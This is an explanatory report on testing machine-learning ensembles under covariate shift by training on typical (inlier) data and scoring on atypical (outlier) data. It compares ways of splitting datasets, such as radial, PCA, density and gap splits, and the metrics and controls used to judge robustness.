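# Ensemble robustness when models are trained on inliers and tested on outliers

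## What does it mean to train on inliers and test on outliers?

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models whose predictions are combined into one by averaging or majority vote. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than their members on data that resemble the training data, but they may lose this advantage on unusual inputs. One way to test this is to sort a dataset by how typical each point is, train the ensemble on the typical points (the inliers), and measure its accuracy on the atypical ones (the outliers).

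The models in this report are trained by supervised learning, in which an algorithm uses inputs with known answers to fit a rule that predicts the answer for a new input. The input, x, is a list of measurements or "features", such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and the answer, y, is also called the label. Researchers usually check the rule by setting aside a random part of the examples, fitting on the rest and counting the errors on the part set aside. In cross-validation, which Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, call basic but extremely efficient, the researcher splits the data into equal folds, trains on all but one, tests on that one, and repeats until each fold has been used for testing. Both methods draw the test points from the same source as the training points, but outside the laboratory new inputs often come from a different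 source.

### Covariate shift and its neighbours

Let p stand for the distribution of the training data and q for the distribution of the data on which the model has to work. Covariate shift means that q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The mix of inputs changes, and the relation between input and label stays put. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input feature.)

Suppose a hospital trains a model in August to predict pneumonia from a patient's age, symptoms and chest X-ray. In autumn it opens a ward for the elderly, and the average patient is now much older. An eighty-year-old with a given cough and X-ray is exactly as likely to have pneumonia as before, but the hospital sees many more eighty-year-olds. This is covariate shift, which clinical researchers also call case-mix shift. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues,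 2025) uses the second term and gives the example of a model built on adults and applied to children.

Then winter comes. The August model is borrowed from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, who imagine that 0.1% of the training patients had pneumonia and that by January the model flags 5%. Here p(y), the share of patients who are ill, has changed, while p(x|y) has not: pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. This is label shift. It is easy to mistake for covariate shift, since the mix of X-rays changes too, but it has a different effect on p(y|x). Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a cough means pneumonia less than 1% of the time. When 5% have it, a cough means pneumonia about 30% of the time. The same input now calls for a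 different prediction, which never happens under covariate shift. (There is a degenerate exception, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions: if the input settles the label with certainty, both descriptions can hold at once.)

Finally, suppose the hospital tightens its criteria and doctors record pneumonia only after a positive laboratory test. The patients and their X-rays are the same, but some who would have counted as cases in August no longer do. This change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same is usually called concept shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, see no clear remedy unless one can assume something about how the criteria changed. Otherwise, someone may have to relabel the data.

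Papers name these shifts inconsistently, so the formula is more reliable than the name. Castro and colleagues use "population", "prevalence" and "annotation" shift for roughly these cases, and *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x).

### Familiar inputs in new proportions, and inputs never seen

Covariate shift covers two situations that have little in common in practice. In the milder one, the training data include every kind of patient the model will meet, but in different proportions. For example, 20% of the training patients might be over 65, compared with half of the new ones. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000. It multiplies each training example's contribution to the error by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Each older patient then counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times,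 so the weighted training set has the same proportions as the new patients, and its average error estimates the error on them. Elayan and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the weights would be unnecessary, because training would find the correct model anyway wherever the two populations overlap. The weights help because a model fitted to a finite sample tends to be most accurate where the training data are dense.

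The formula fails where p(x) is zero. If the August hospital admitted nobody over 65, there is no one to count 2.5 times. A distribution's support is the region in which it can produce points. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formally defines it as the set of points x for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. For reweighting, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) requires the training density to be at least some ε > 0 everywhere that test inputs can fall. The method doesn't apply if no such ε exists, and if the largest one is tiny, the estimate varies greatly with a few heavily weighted points.

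Outside the support of the training distribution, p(y|x) could take any value without contradicting that distribution, which is why Chen and Xia call the usual measures of concept shift ill-defined once the supports differ. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, reserve the word "extrapolation" for inference at such inputs. Their example is a drug trial on adults whose results someone wants to apply to infants. Such extrapolation is impossible without an added assumption, which can be explicit, such as a linear relationship or a physical law, or implicit in the choice of model. A decision tree, for instance, cuts the input space into boxes and predicts a constant in each, so beyond the last training point it continues the constant of the outermost box.

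Johansson and colleagues give a small example of the difficulty. The inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. All the training points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants. The rules "predict 1 if the point is in the upper half" and "predict 1 if the point is in the left half" both fit these points perfectly. On test points from the other two quadrants, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. The training data don't favour either rule, and adding more points from the same two quadrants would not help.

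The distinction is less clear in real datasets. A bell curve has unlimited support, so strictly no point lies outside it, yet a model trained on a thousand draws has almost no data far out in the tail. In a finite sample, the main question is whether there are training points near the test point. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, explain that for methods that predict by averaging over neighbours, enough neighbours will eventually accumulate around a test point if the training distribution gives its surroundings some probability. This may take a great deal of data. Barbiero and colleagues instead propose that a model probably extrapolates when the test point falls outside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. They concede that this can mislead, since a point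 slightly outside the hull may be easier to predict than one inside it with no training points nearby.

### What counts as an outlier here

An inlier is a point near the centre or bulk of a dataset, and an outlier is a point far from it, by some stated measure of distance or density. Whether a point is an outlier depends on the dataset. For example, a 97-year-old patient is an outlier in a general hospital but not in a ward for the elderly. The choice of measure also strongly affects which points count as outliers.

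Here, an outlier is an unusual case with correct data, although in everyday data analysis the word often suggests a faulty reading that should be deleted. The 97-year-old's age and diagnosis are both correct. A mislabelled point, by contrast, may be an ordinary case, such as a 50-year-old patient whose pneumonia a clerk recorded as bronchitis. Testing on wrong labels would count correct predictions as errors.

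When a model is trained on inliers and tested on outliers, each outlier has a correct label among those the model can predict. This differs from inputs of an unknown class, which researchers often also discuss as "out-of-distribution" data. If a model has to choose between pneumonia and heart failure and the patient has a collapsed lung, neither answer is correct, and the best the system can do is abstain and call a doctor. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, reports that algorithms in a 2019 challenge had particular difficulty with diagnoses absent from training, and warns of confident answers where deferral would be safer. Testing on outliers of known classes measures whether the ensemble predicts the correct label, so a method that is good at recognising strange inputs need not do well.

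### How people build ensembles

An ensemble of identical members makes the same predictions as a single member but uses more compute. An ensemble can outperform its members only if they make different errors on unseen data, so every method for building one needs some source of variation.

A deep ensemble uses random restarts: the same neural network is trained several times from different random starting weights, and the members' predictions are averaged. Bagging trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original training set, so some points appear more than once and others are left out. A random forest applies bagging to decision trees and also restricts each tree to random subsets of the features as it grows. Boosting, of which AdaBoost is the classic version, trains members in sequence, with each new member focusing on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

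All of these methods get their variation from the training points or the random start, and none of them controls what the members predict away from the training points. In the two-quadrant example, five restarts could all learn the left-right rule, agree with each other, and be wrong on every test point. If they instead split between the rules, their average would at least show some uncertainty.

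### How to read an AUC

Many of these experiments concern yes-or-no labels and report a number called AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of false alarms it raises, as one moves the threshold for saying "yes". The area has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two pneumonia patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (In medical papers the same quantity often appears as the C statistic.)

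AUC needs no threshold, and it does not change merely because positive cases become more common. This is useful here because remote patients may well be sicker than typical ones. AUC also does not depend on the size of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would make the predicted probabilities badly wrong without changing the AUC.

### Where the test comes from, and what it can reveal

The phrase comes from *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the AAAI conference of 2020. They suspected that ensembles built to differ on the training data might still behave alike away from it, and they proposed a training method to prevent that. To test the method on inputs away from the training data, they trained on the half of each dataset nearest the centre and tested on the rest. In their conclusion, they describe covariate shift "as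 measured by training on inliers and testing on outliers".

A random split can't expose this problem because nearly every test point has training points around it, so rules that agree on the training data mostly agree on the test data too. In the two-quadrant example, both rules would score 100% on a random fifth of the available points. Only test points in the empty quadrants would distinguish them. Similarly, the members of an ensemble may barely disagree in the bulk of the data and disagree a lot outside it, or the reverse.

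Testing at another hospital is closer to what people care about, but it changes many things at once, so if accuracy drops, it is hard to say why. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets and found that any two of them differed significantly on every summary statistic for between 18 and 29 of 48 measured characteristics. The labels can change too. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside monitoring system, the expected changes at a new site are a different mix of referrals, a different rate of deterioration, and possibly earlier treatment that makes the same readings less ominous. Even a change that looks like pure covariate shift may not be one, because an unmeasured factor can influence both the inputs and the outcome, a possibility that *A Unified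 Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* includes in its definition.

Splitting a single population into inliers and outliers avoids this because the split depends only on x, so both groups have the same p(y|x). Castro and colleagues state the general principle that selection based only on the input leaves p(y|x) unchanged. This holds even if important variables went unmeasured. A drop in accuracy on the outliers therefore cannot come from new diagnostic criteria or a new treatment policy. The test also needs only one labelled dataset.

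A drawback of this split is that it is somewhat artificial. A hospital, for example, would not lose all its ordinary patients and keep only the unusual ones. The split also has a sharp cutoff, so some "outliers" are very close to training points while others are far away, and a single average over all of them mixes easy extrapolation with hard.

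## How should a dataset be divided into inliers and outliers?

To divide a dataset into inliers and outliers, a researcher needs a rule that ranks the points from typical to remote and a cutoff in that ranking. Papers use many rules, and a point that is remote under one can be typical under another. Any rule should depend only on the inputs.

### Why the rule should use only the inputs

Bayes' rule shows why. Let S = 1 mean that a point goes into the training set. Among the training points, the relation between input and label is

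p(y|x, S=1) = p(y|x) · P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|x).

If the rule uses only x, the label adds no information about S beyond x, so the two probabilities on the right are equal and the fraction is 1. The same holds for the test points.

Dividing a dataset by its labels gives a misleading test of extrapolation. Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in hospital. For seventy-year-olds with a certain illness, the length of stay follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 3 days. A researcher trains on stays under 10 days and tests on longer ones. These patients average 7.6 days in the training set and 12.4 in the test set. A model that perfectly fits the training data predicts 7.6 days and seems to extrapolate badly, although the test patients have the same inputs as the training patients.

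*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately splits its data by label. Each of its 114 tables comes from a program that computes the answer to a mathematics problem from varying inputs, and the benchmark holds out the 20% of rows with the largest answers. In samples of 128 rows from the school-level problems, 96.2% of the held-out answers exceed every training answer, but 82.3% of the held-out rows have every main input within its training range. The labels contain no noise, so the bias in the hospital example doesn't arise, and the same program generates both the training and held-out rows. But this split tests whether a model can predict a larger number than it has seen, mostly from familiar inputs. Ensembles of decision trees fail this test almost by definition, because they cannot predict a value above the largest training label.

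A split based only on the inputs has to use inputs that the model receives. Carpentieri, Velichko and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable AI-Assisted Early Reliability Prediction for a Two-Parameter Parallel Root-Finding Scheme*, studied an equation-solving algorithm with two settings. They ran it at every point of a 60 × 60 grid of settings, trained a model on the points nearest the grid's centre, and tested it on the points around the edge. The model predicts a reliability score from the first few values of a curve that describes how stable the algorithm's early steps are, but it never receives the two settings. The same early values might lead to one score at the centre and another at the edge, so p(y|x) may change.

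The inputs may also hardly differ between inliers and outliers. With 11 values of the curve as input, the best model explained 89.3% of the variance in the scores at the edge, compared with 90.5% on a random split. The model may extrapolate well, or settings at the edge may produce much the same curves as settings at the centre, in which case the model barely had to extrapolate.

### Splits around a centre

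For their radial split, Ross and colleagues first turn each category into a column of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding). They then standardise every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and compute each row's distance from the origin, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²), where d is the number of columns. They train on the rows whose distance is below the median and use the rest for validation and testing.

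Because of that last step, Ross and colleagues also tuned their models on outliers, picking each method's settings by its AUC on validation points from the remote half. A hospital that expects unfamiliar patients usually has no labelled ones to tune on. The arrangement may also favour methods with more settings. They tried five ensemble sizes for every method, plus 16 penalty strengths for methods with a diversity penalty, including their own. They could therefore choose from 80 combinations for each of those methods, but only five for plain random restarts.

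The median cut always puts the same rows in the inner half, so the error bars across repeated runs mostly measure the effect of random starting weights. They don't measure how much the result would vary with a different sample of patients. Drawing a random 80% of the rows before each split would add that variation.

The radial split assumes that the data form a single, roughly round cloud. In a hospital with only a neonatal ward and a geriatric ward, the average age might be 40, though no patient is anywhere near that age. If a 40-year-old were then admitted, a radial split on age would classify them as the most typical patient in the hospital.

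Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the inputs vary most, and rows can be split by their position along it instead of their distance from a centre. In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) project each row onto this direction, train on the middle half (the 25th to the 75th percentile), and treat the two ends as outliers. They set aside 10% of the training region as an ordinary test set and 5% of the remainder for validation, so no outlier influences the tuning. They were testing whether models recognise outliers as unfamiliar, but the same split works for measuring accuracy.

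The PCA split assumes that the direction of greatest variance matters for the label, but it may not, because PCA doesn't use labels. A patient with a typical value on the first component counts as an inlier, even with extreme values in every other direction. If the variance is about the same in all directions, the first component is close to arbitrary, and a new sample could give a completely different one.

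A third option is to define inliers as the points inside a box. In *MOT-SR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that searches for equations that fit scientific data and still hold at its edges. They compute the p-th and (100 − p)-th percentiles of each input. A row is an inlier if all its inputs lie between these bounds, and an outlier otherwise. They try every whole number p from 10 to 49 and keep the one that divides the rows most evenly.

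The box suits problems with few inputs. With two independent inputs, p = 15 gives a nearly even division, since 0.7² = 0.49. With ten independent inputs, even the widest box they allow (p = 10) contains only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the rows. A wider box could restore an even division, but with 100 independent inputs each interval would have to cover 99.3% of the values, and the average outlier would be extreme in only about 1.4 of its 100 inputs.

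Wang and colleagues also use the outer points sensibly. They fit an equation's constants to the points inside the box, use the points outside it to choose between equations, and keep a separate test set for the final result.

### Splits by local density, hulls and clusters

Density splits handle the hospital with two wards better, because they depend on how many other patients are nearby. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025) standardise the features and estimate the density with a Gaussian kernel, which places a bell-shaped bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. They treat the 10% of points with the lowest density as the extrapolation region. For a single bell-shaped cloud with equal spread in all directions, the true density falls steadily with distance from the centre, so ranking the points by it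 would give the same order as a radial split.

The scores depend heavily on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. Ramlan and colleagues set it to 0.3 standard deviations. At this width, a neighbour one unit away adds only 0.4% as much to a point's density as the point's own bump does, and a neighbour two units away adds practically nothing. In data with many features, most points are further apart than that, so they get nearly the same score. A wider bandwidth helps, and so does leaving out each point's own bump.

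*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) uses density somewhat differently. It estimates the density of the states that a control program visits in a simulation of a cart swinging up a pole, then labels a fixed set of other states as familiar or unfamiliar according to that density. This is closer to real use, where the training data come first and new inputs arrive afterwards.

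A simpler version of the density split ranks points by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour and holds out those with the largest distances. The choice of k determines whether small, tight groups count as outliers. If five patients share a rare syndrome, each has a close neighbour, so all five count as inliers when k is 1. When k is 10, the distance is measured to a patient outside the group, so they become outliers.

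One can also split the data using the convex hull, which Barbiero and colleagues proposed as a marker of extrapolation. The researcher moves the points at the corners of the hull to the test set, then repeats this with the remaining points until the test set is large enough. This method needs no bandwidth, and rescaling the features doesn't change which points are corners. But the hull includes any gaps between groups of points, so in the two-ward hospital it also covers the empty ages in the middle.

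Finally, a researcher can group the inputs with a clustering algorithm and hold out whole clusters, which resembles the arrival of a new kind of patient. The held-out cluster may lie between the others, so its points can be isolated without being far from the overall centre. This method works best when the data form distinct clusters. Many algorithms return as many clusters as the researcher requests, even when no gaps separate the points into groups, and the held-out cluster is then only a neighbouring part of the same population.

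### Gap splits test something else

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced a split that holds out the middle of the data. They sort the rows by one feature, hold out the middle third, and train on the outer two thirds, reserving a tenth of these for validation. They repeat this for every feature, so D features give D splits. De Mathelin and colleagues also hold out the middle when they reverse the PCA split, training on the two ends of the first component and holding out the middle half. In their experiments, these middle points were generally harder to recognise as unfamiliar than points at the ends.

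Points in the gap lie outside the support of the training data, so predicting there is extrapolation under Pfister and Bühlmann's definition. In the everyday sense it is interpolation, because there is training data on both sides. A model that fits a smooth curve between the two sides may predict well in the gap but badly beyond the outermost training points, so testing in the gap can't replace testing on outliers.

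A gap may not be difficult to predict. Foong and colleagues found that an ordinary network failed catastrophically in the gaps of two datasets but was competitive with more elaborate methods on three others. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, cut gaps only in features that correlate with the label, since a gap in an irrelevant feature need not matter. Even so, some of their gaps were easier than the surrounding data. On a dataset of yacht drag, an ensemble of networks trained on random subsamples had a typical error of 0.51 inside a gap in the boat's speed and 1.21 outside it. Drag rises steeply at high speed, so it is probably easier to predict at middle speeds. On a dataset of concrete strength with a gap in plasticiser content, the error was higher inside the gap (7.55) than outside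 it (4.70).

| Split | Training points | Held-out points | Assumption | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | Nearest the mean, after standardising | The farther half | One roughly round cloud | Mild when there are many features |
| PCA | Middle half of the first component | Both ends | The widest direction matters for the label | Ignores all other directions |
| Reverse PCA | Both ends of the first component | Middle half | As above | Tests interpolation |
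| Percentile box | All inputs within central bounds | At least one input outside | Few inputs | One extreme value is enough |
| Centre to periphery of a grid | Settings near the grid's centre | Settings near its edge | The settings are model inputs | Otherwise p(y\|x) may change |
| Density | Dense regions | Sparse regions | A sensible bandwidth | Near-ties when there are many features |
| Nearest neighbour | Points with close neighbours | Isolated points | A meaningful distance | Small groups pass as inliers |
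| Convex hull | Inner layers | Outer layers | Few features, no large holes | Nearly every point can be a corner |
| Clusters | Some clusters | Other clusters | The clusters are real | Neighbouring slices of one cloud |
| Gap | Both sides of a band | The band | The feature matters for the label | Tests interpolation |
| Sorted by label | Low labels | High labels | Labels without noise | Changes p(y\|x) if there is noise |

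### Why the radial split gets milder as features are added

Suppose the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). With two features, the median distance from the origin is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. With 100 features, it is about 10, because the squared distance is a sum of 100 terms that average 1 each. The standard deviation of the distances is still about 0.7 in both cases.

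| | 2 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the origin | 1.18 | 10.0 |
| Standard deviation of the distance | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Average distance of inliers | 0.73 | 9.4 |
| Average distance of outliers | 1.78 | 10.5 |
| Standard deviation of one feature among inliers | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Standard deviation of one feature among outliers | 1.30 | 1.05 |

As the number of features grows, the split stays completely sharp but becomes hard to distinguish from a random one. With two features, the outliers are on average 2.4 times as far from the centre as the inliers. With 100 features, they are only 12% farther out, and a histogram of any single feature looks almost the same in both halves. The outliers are also only slightly farther from the training data. The typical distance between an outlier and a training point is about 14.1, compared with 13.3 between two inliers.

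Real features are usually correlated, which makes the problem less severe. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, the spread of the squared distance is roughly that of (Σλ)²/Σλ² independent features. For example, a hundred measurements that mostly reflect five underlying conditions may behave like five features. This effective number of features is worth computing before comparing radial splits across datasets, since the same median cut can be a severe test on one dataset and a trivial test on another.

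Peeling off the outermost convex layer also fails on the 100-feature cloud, because it removes nearly every point at once. A typical point lies about 10 units from the origin. Along the line from the origin through that point, the positions of the other points follow a standard normal distribution, so the largest among a thousand of them is only a little above 3. A plane perpendicular to the line, 5 units from the origin, therefore separates the point from all the others, so the point lies outside their convex hull.

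The PCA split separates inliers from outliers by the same amount along its chosen direction, however many features there are. For a normal distribution, the middle half averages 0.32 standard deviations from the centre and the two ends average 1.27. But with 100 independent features, the distribution doesn't shift at all along the other 99 directions.

### Which features decide who is an outlier

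If the features are not standardised, their units affect how much each one influences the split. For example, if age has a standard deviation of 20 years and white blood cell count has one of 3,000 cells per microlitre, the cell count contributes 22,500 times as much to the average squared distance, so age has almost no effect on the split. After standardising, both contribute equally.

Skewed measurements remain a problem. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has a long upper tail. Suppose its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A reading of 4 then adds about 23 to the squared distance if the researcher standardises the raw values, but about 8 if they take logarithms before standardising. Both choices are valid, but the same patient can fall in different halves depending on which one the researcher makes.

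Rare categories have an even larger effect. If a share p of patients belongs to a category, its column has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so a patient in the category has a standardised value of √((1 − p)/p). This value is 1 when the category contains half the patients, but about 9.95 when it contains 1% of them, which adds 99 to the squared distance. Ten independent, normally distributed features together add 10 on average, and more than 23 for only one patient in a hundred. So every patient in the rare category becomes an outlier, even if their other measurements are ordinary. Ross and colleagues used a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms that has only categorical features, and the radial split there largely ranks mushrooms by how rare their attributes are.

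This also affects training. If all the patients in a category are outliers, its column is constant in the training set, and the network learns nothing specific about it. The column's weight depends mostly on its random starting value and on any penalty on large weights. At test time the input jumps from −0.1 to 9.95, and the network multiplies it by this nearly arbitrary weight. Averaging several networks may well help here, since their arbitrary weights partly cancel, but that would be weak evidence of how the ensemble handles an unusually high blood pressure. A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring distance on the numerical features only and testing on unseen categories separately.

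Redundant features cause the same variation to be counted more than once. If five of the columns are markers of kidney function, a patient with kidney failure is far from the mean in all five. The Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), corrects for this by using the covariance matrix Σ to count shared variation once. However, it also magnifies deviations in directions where the data barely vary, and these may be mostly measurement noise.

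Features that don't affect the label make the split a weaker test of extrapolation. If only two of the 100 independent features above affect the label, the radial split changes their standard deviation only from 0.94 in training to 1.05 in testing, so a model can score well on the "outliers" without extrapolating along either feature. Thakur and colleagues address this by choosing features that correlate with the label, and the same method can be used with other splits. It uses the labels only to choose the features, after which the split depends only on x. However, a simple correlation can miss a U-shaped relation, such as a risk that is high for both very low and very high blood pressure.

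For images, distance between raw pixels means little. De Mathelin and colleagues consider Euclidean distance generally irrelevant in high-dimensional input spaces, and note that researchers instead look for distances in an encoded space, such as the internal features of a trained network. Those features are still a function of x, so a split based on them leaves p(y|x) unchanged, but which images count as outliers then depends on what that network learned to distinguish.

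### Hard boundaries and graded ones

All the splits above that rank points by their inputs have a hard boundary, with only the points on one side used for training, so the supports of the two halves are disjoint. Importance weighting then fails because the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is infinite on the outliers and zero on every training point, which discards the whole training set. This happens even in the 100-feature example, where the two halves are nearly alike. Comparing ensembles with reweighting on a hard split is therefore meaningless, and any accuracy a model achieves on the outliers has to come from how it extrapolates past the boundary.

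In a graded split, the researcher chooses a probability s(x) that falls with distance. Each point enters the training set with that probability and otherwise goes to the test set. Because s depends only on x, p(y|x) is the same in both sets. If half of all points end up in training, the weight is w(x) = (1 − s(x))/s(x), which is finite wherever s(x) is above zero.

For example, if half the patients are typical (s = 0.9) and half are remote (s = 0.1), the training set is 90% typical patients and 10% remote ones. Each typical patient gets a weight of 0.11, and each remote patient gets a weight of 9. Reweighting is possible, but the few remote patients dominate the result. 1,000 weighted examples carry about as much information as 123 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². A researcher can vary s to move gradually from a random split to a hard one and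 see where each method starts to fail.

Real populations mostly shift in this graded way, as when a hospital that has seen few patients over 90 begins to see more of them, so the graded split is closer to what most users face. The hard split is a better test of how ensemble members behave where they have no training data. A researcher with time for only one can reasonably compromise by using a hard split with several distance bands, training on the inner half of the data and reporting separate results for the next 10% of points, the 10% after that, and so on. Leaving out a strip of points just beyond the boundary also removes test points that are nearly identical to training points.

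### Artificial and natural splits

Natural splits follow a division that already exists in the data, such as time, place or the device that made the measurement. De Mathelin and colleagues built three such splits from images of city traffic used for counting vehicles. In the first, they train on images from five randomly chosen cameras and test on images from five others, with around 20,000 images in each set. In the second, the outliers are about 1,000 images in which a large vehicle blocks much of the view. In the third, they train on images taken before 2 pm on a single day and test on later ones, as the weather worsens.

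These shifts are real, and no one had to decide how to scale the features. But in the weather split, raindrops gradually covered the lenses after 4 pm, and the human annotator could no longer count the vehicles accurately in some of the later images. The relation between image and label changed along with the images, so some of a model's measured error on the later images comes from errors in the labels. Splitting on any feature of the images would not have changed p(y|x), but splitting by time can, unless the model receives the time as an input and has seen examples from both periods.

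A natural split may also contain little input shift. Two cameras on similar streets can produce similar pictures, and two years of hospital records may differ mainly in billing codes. There is also usually only one example of each kind of shift, such as one change of weather or one new hospital. With cameras, however, the researcher can draw different groups of five and measure how much the result varies.

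If an ensemble does better than a single model on both an artificial and a natural split, that is much stronger evidence than either result alone, because the two kinds of split have opposite weaknesses.

### A procedure

The following steps suit a table with a few thousand rows and avoid most of the problems above.

1. Group rows that belong to the same patient, machine or other entity, and keep each group on one side. Otherwise the model may recognise a test patient from an earlier visit.
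2. Choose the features that define distance. Leave out identifiers and features with no plausible relation to the label, take logarithms of very skewed measurements, and treat rare categories separately. Standardise what remains.
3. Rank the groups by distance from the centre and, separately, by distance to the tenth nearest neighbour. If the rankings differ greatly, the data probably have several clusters, and the nearest-neighbour ranking is the safer one.
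4. Put the inner 50% in the training region, discard the next 10%, and divide the outer 40% into four bands for testing. Set aside a random fifth of the training region as an inlier test set.
5. Compare the distances from each band to the nearest training points with those from the inlier test set. If they are about equal, the split is nearly random. Use fewer features or a PCA split.
6. Look for columns that are constant in the training region, and check that every band contains enough cases of each label.
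7. Tune the models without the outer bands. One way is to repeat the split inside the training region, fitting on its inner part and validating on its outer part, and then to refit on the whole region with the chosen settings.
8. Repeat everything on several random subsamples of the groups, with a second splitting rule, and on a natural split if the data offer one. Fix all of these choices before looking at any result on the outliers.

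## What should be scored on the outliers, and against which controls?

After splitting a dataset, the researcher has to choose a score for the outliers and a control to compare it with. An AUC of 0.83 on outlying patients could mean that the shift lowered the ensemble's performance a lot or not at all, depending on how well a model trained on similar patients would have done.

### What each score misses

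Accuracy is the share of outliers that the ensemble classifies correctly. It ignores confidence, so a wrong diagnosis made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. It also depends on how common each class is. If 10% of typical patients and 40% of outlying patients are ill, a rule that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate on the typical patients and 60% accurate on the outlying ones, even though it ignores the inputs and has an AUC of 0.5 in both groups.

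For numerical labels the usual score is the mean squared error, MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f̄(xᵢ))², where yᵢ is the label of point i, f̄(xᵢ) is the average of the members' predictions for it, and n is the number of points. Extrapolation tends to produce large errors, and a few of these can dominate the MSE. One patient whose hospital stay the ensemble misjudges by 30 days adds as much to the sum as 100 patients misjudged by 3 days. Reporting the median absolute error alongside the MSE shows whether a few large errors dominate.

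Many papers convert the squared error into R² = 1 − MSE/Var(y), the share of variance explained. Var(y) is the variance of the test labels, so R² can change even when the errors don't. A typical error of 2 days gives an R² of 0.75 if the stays have a standard deviation of 4 days, but only 0.36 if the standard deviation is 2.5 days. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fits formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The paper reports R² only within the range of the fitted data, because R² was unstable and often strongly negative on its small extrapolation sets.

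If the ensemble outputs probabilities, the negative log-likelihood is NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p̄ᵢ, where p̄ᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct label of point i. NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily: giving the correct label a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, as much as about 66 correct predictions at 90% confidence. An ensemble can therefore improve its NLL without correcting any diagnoses. If a second member gives the same patient's correct label a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.15 and the penalty falls to 1.9, but the ensemble still chooses the wrong label. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others), also rewards accurate probabilities. Each patient's score has a maximum, so a handful of patients can't dominate the average.

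Calibration error measures whether events with a predicted probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. The common version sorts n predictions into bins and computes ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |a_b − c_b|, where bin b contains n_b predictions, c_b is their average probability and a_b is the share of them that came true. A model that gives every patient a probability equal to the share of patients who are ill has zero calibration error but is useless for diagnosis. Errors can also cancel within a bin, for example if the ensemble is overconfident about infants and underconfident about the very old. Good calibration on inliers may not carry over to outliers. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found little correlation between single networks' ECE on ordinary images and on shifted ones, although a version based on squared differences correlated much better.

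### The score, the drop and the gain

Reports often confuse three quantities: the ensemble's score on the outliers, the drop in its score from inliers to outliers, and its gain over its average member.

| | Accuracy on inliers | Accuracy on outliers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Average member | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| Gain from averaging | 2 points | 1 point | |

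The ensemble is more accurate than its average member on the outliers, but averaging helps half as much there as on the inliers, so the ensemble loses more accuracy to the shift than its average member does. Readers might draw opposite conclusions about robustness depending on which of these results a paper reports in its abstract.

For deployment, the score on the outliers matters most. The drop in accuracy from inliers to outliers can mislead, since a model that guesses has no drop. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, but the second is slightly more accurate after the shift.

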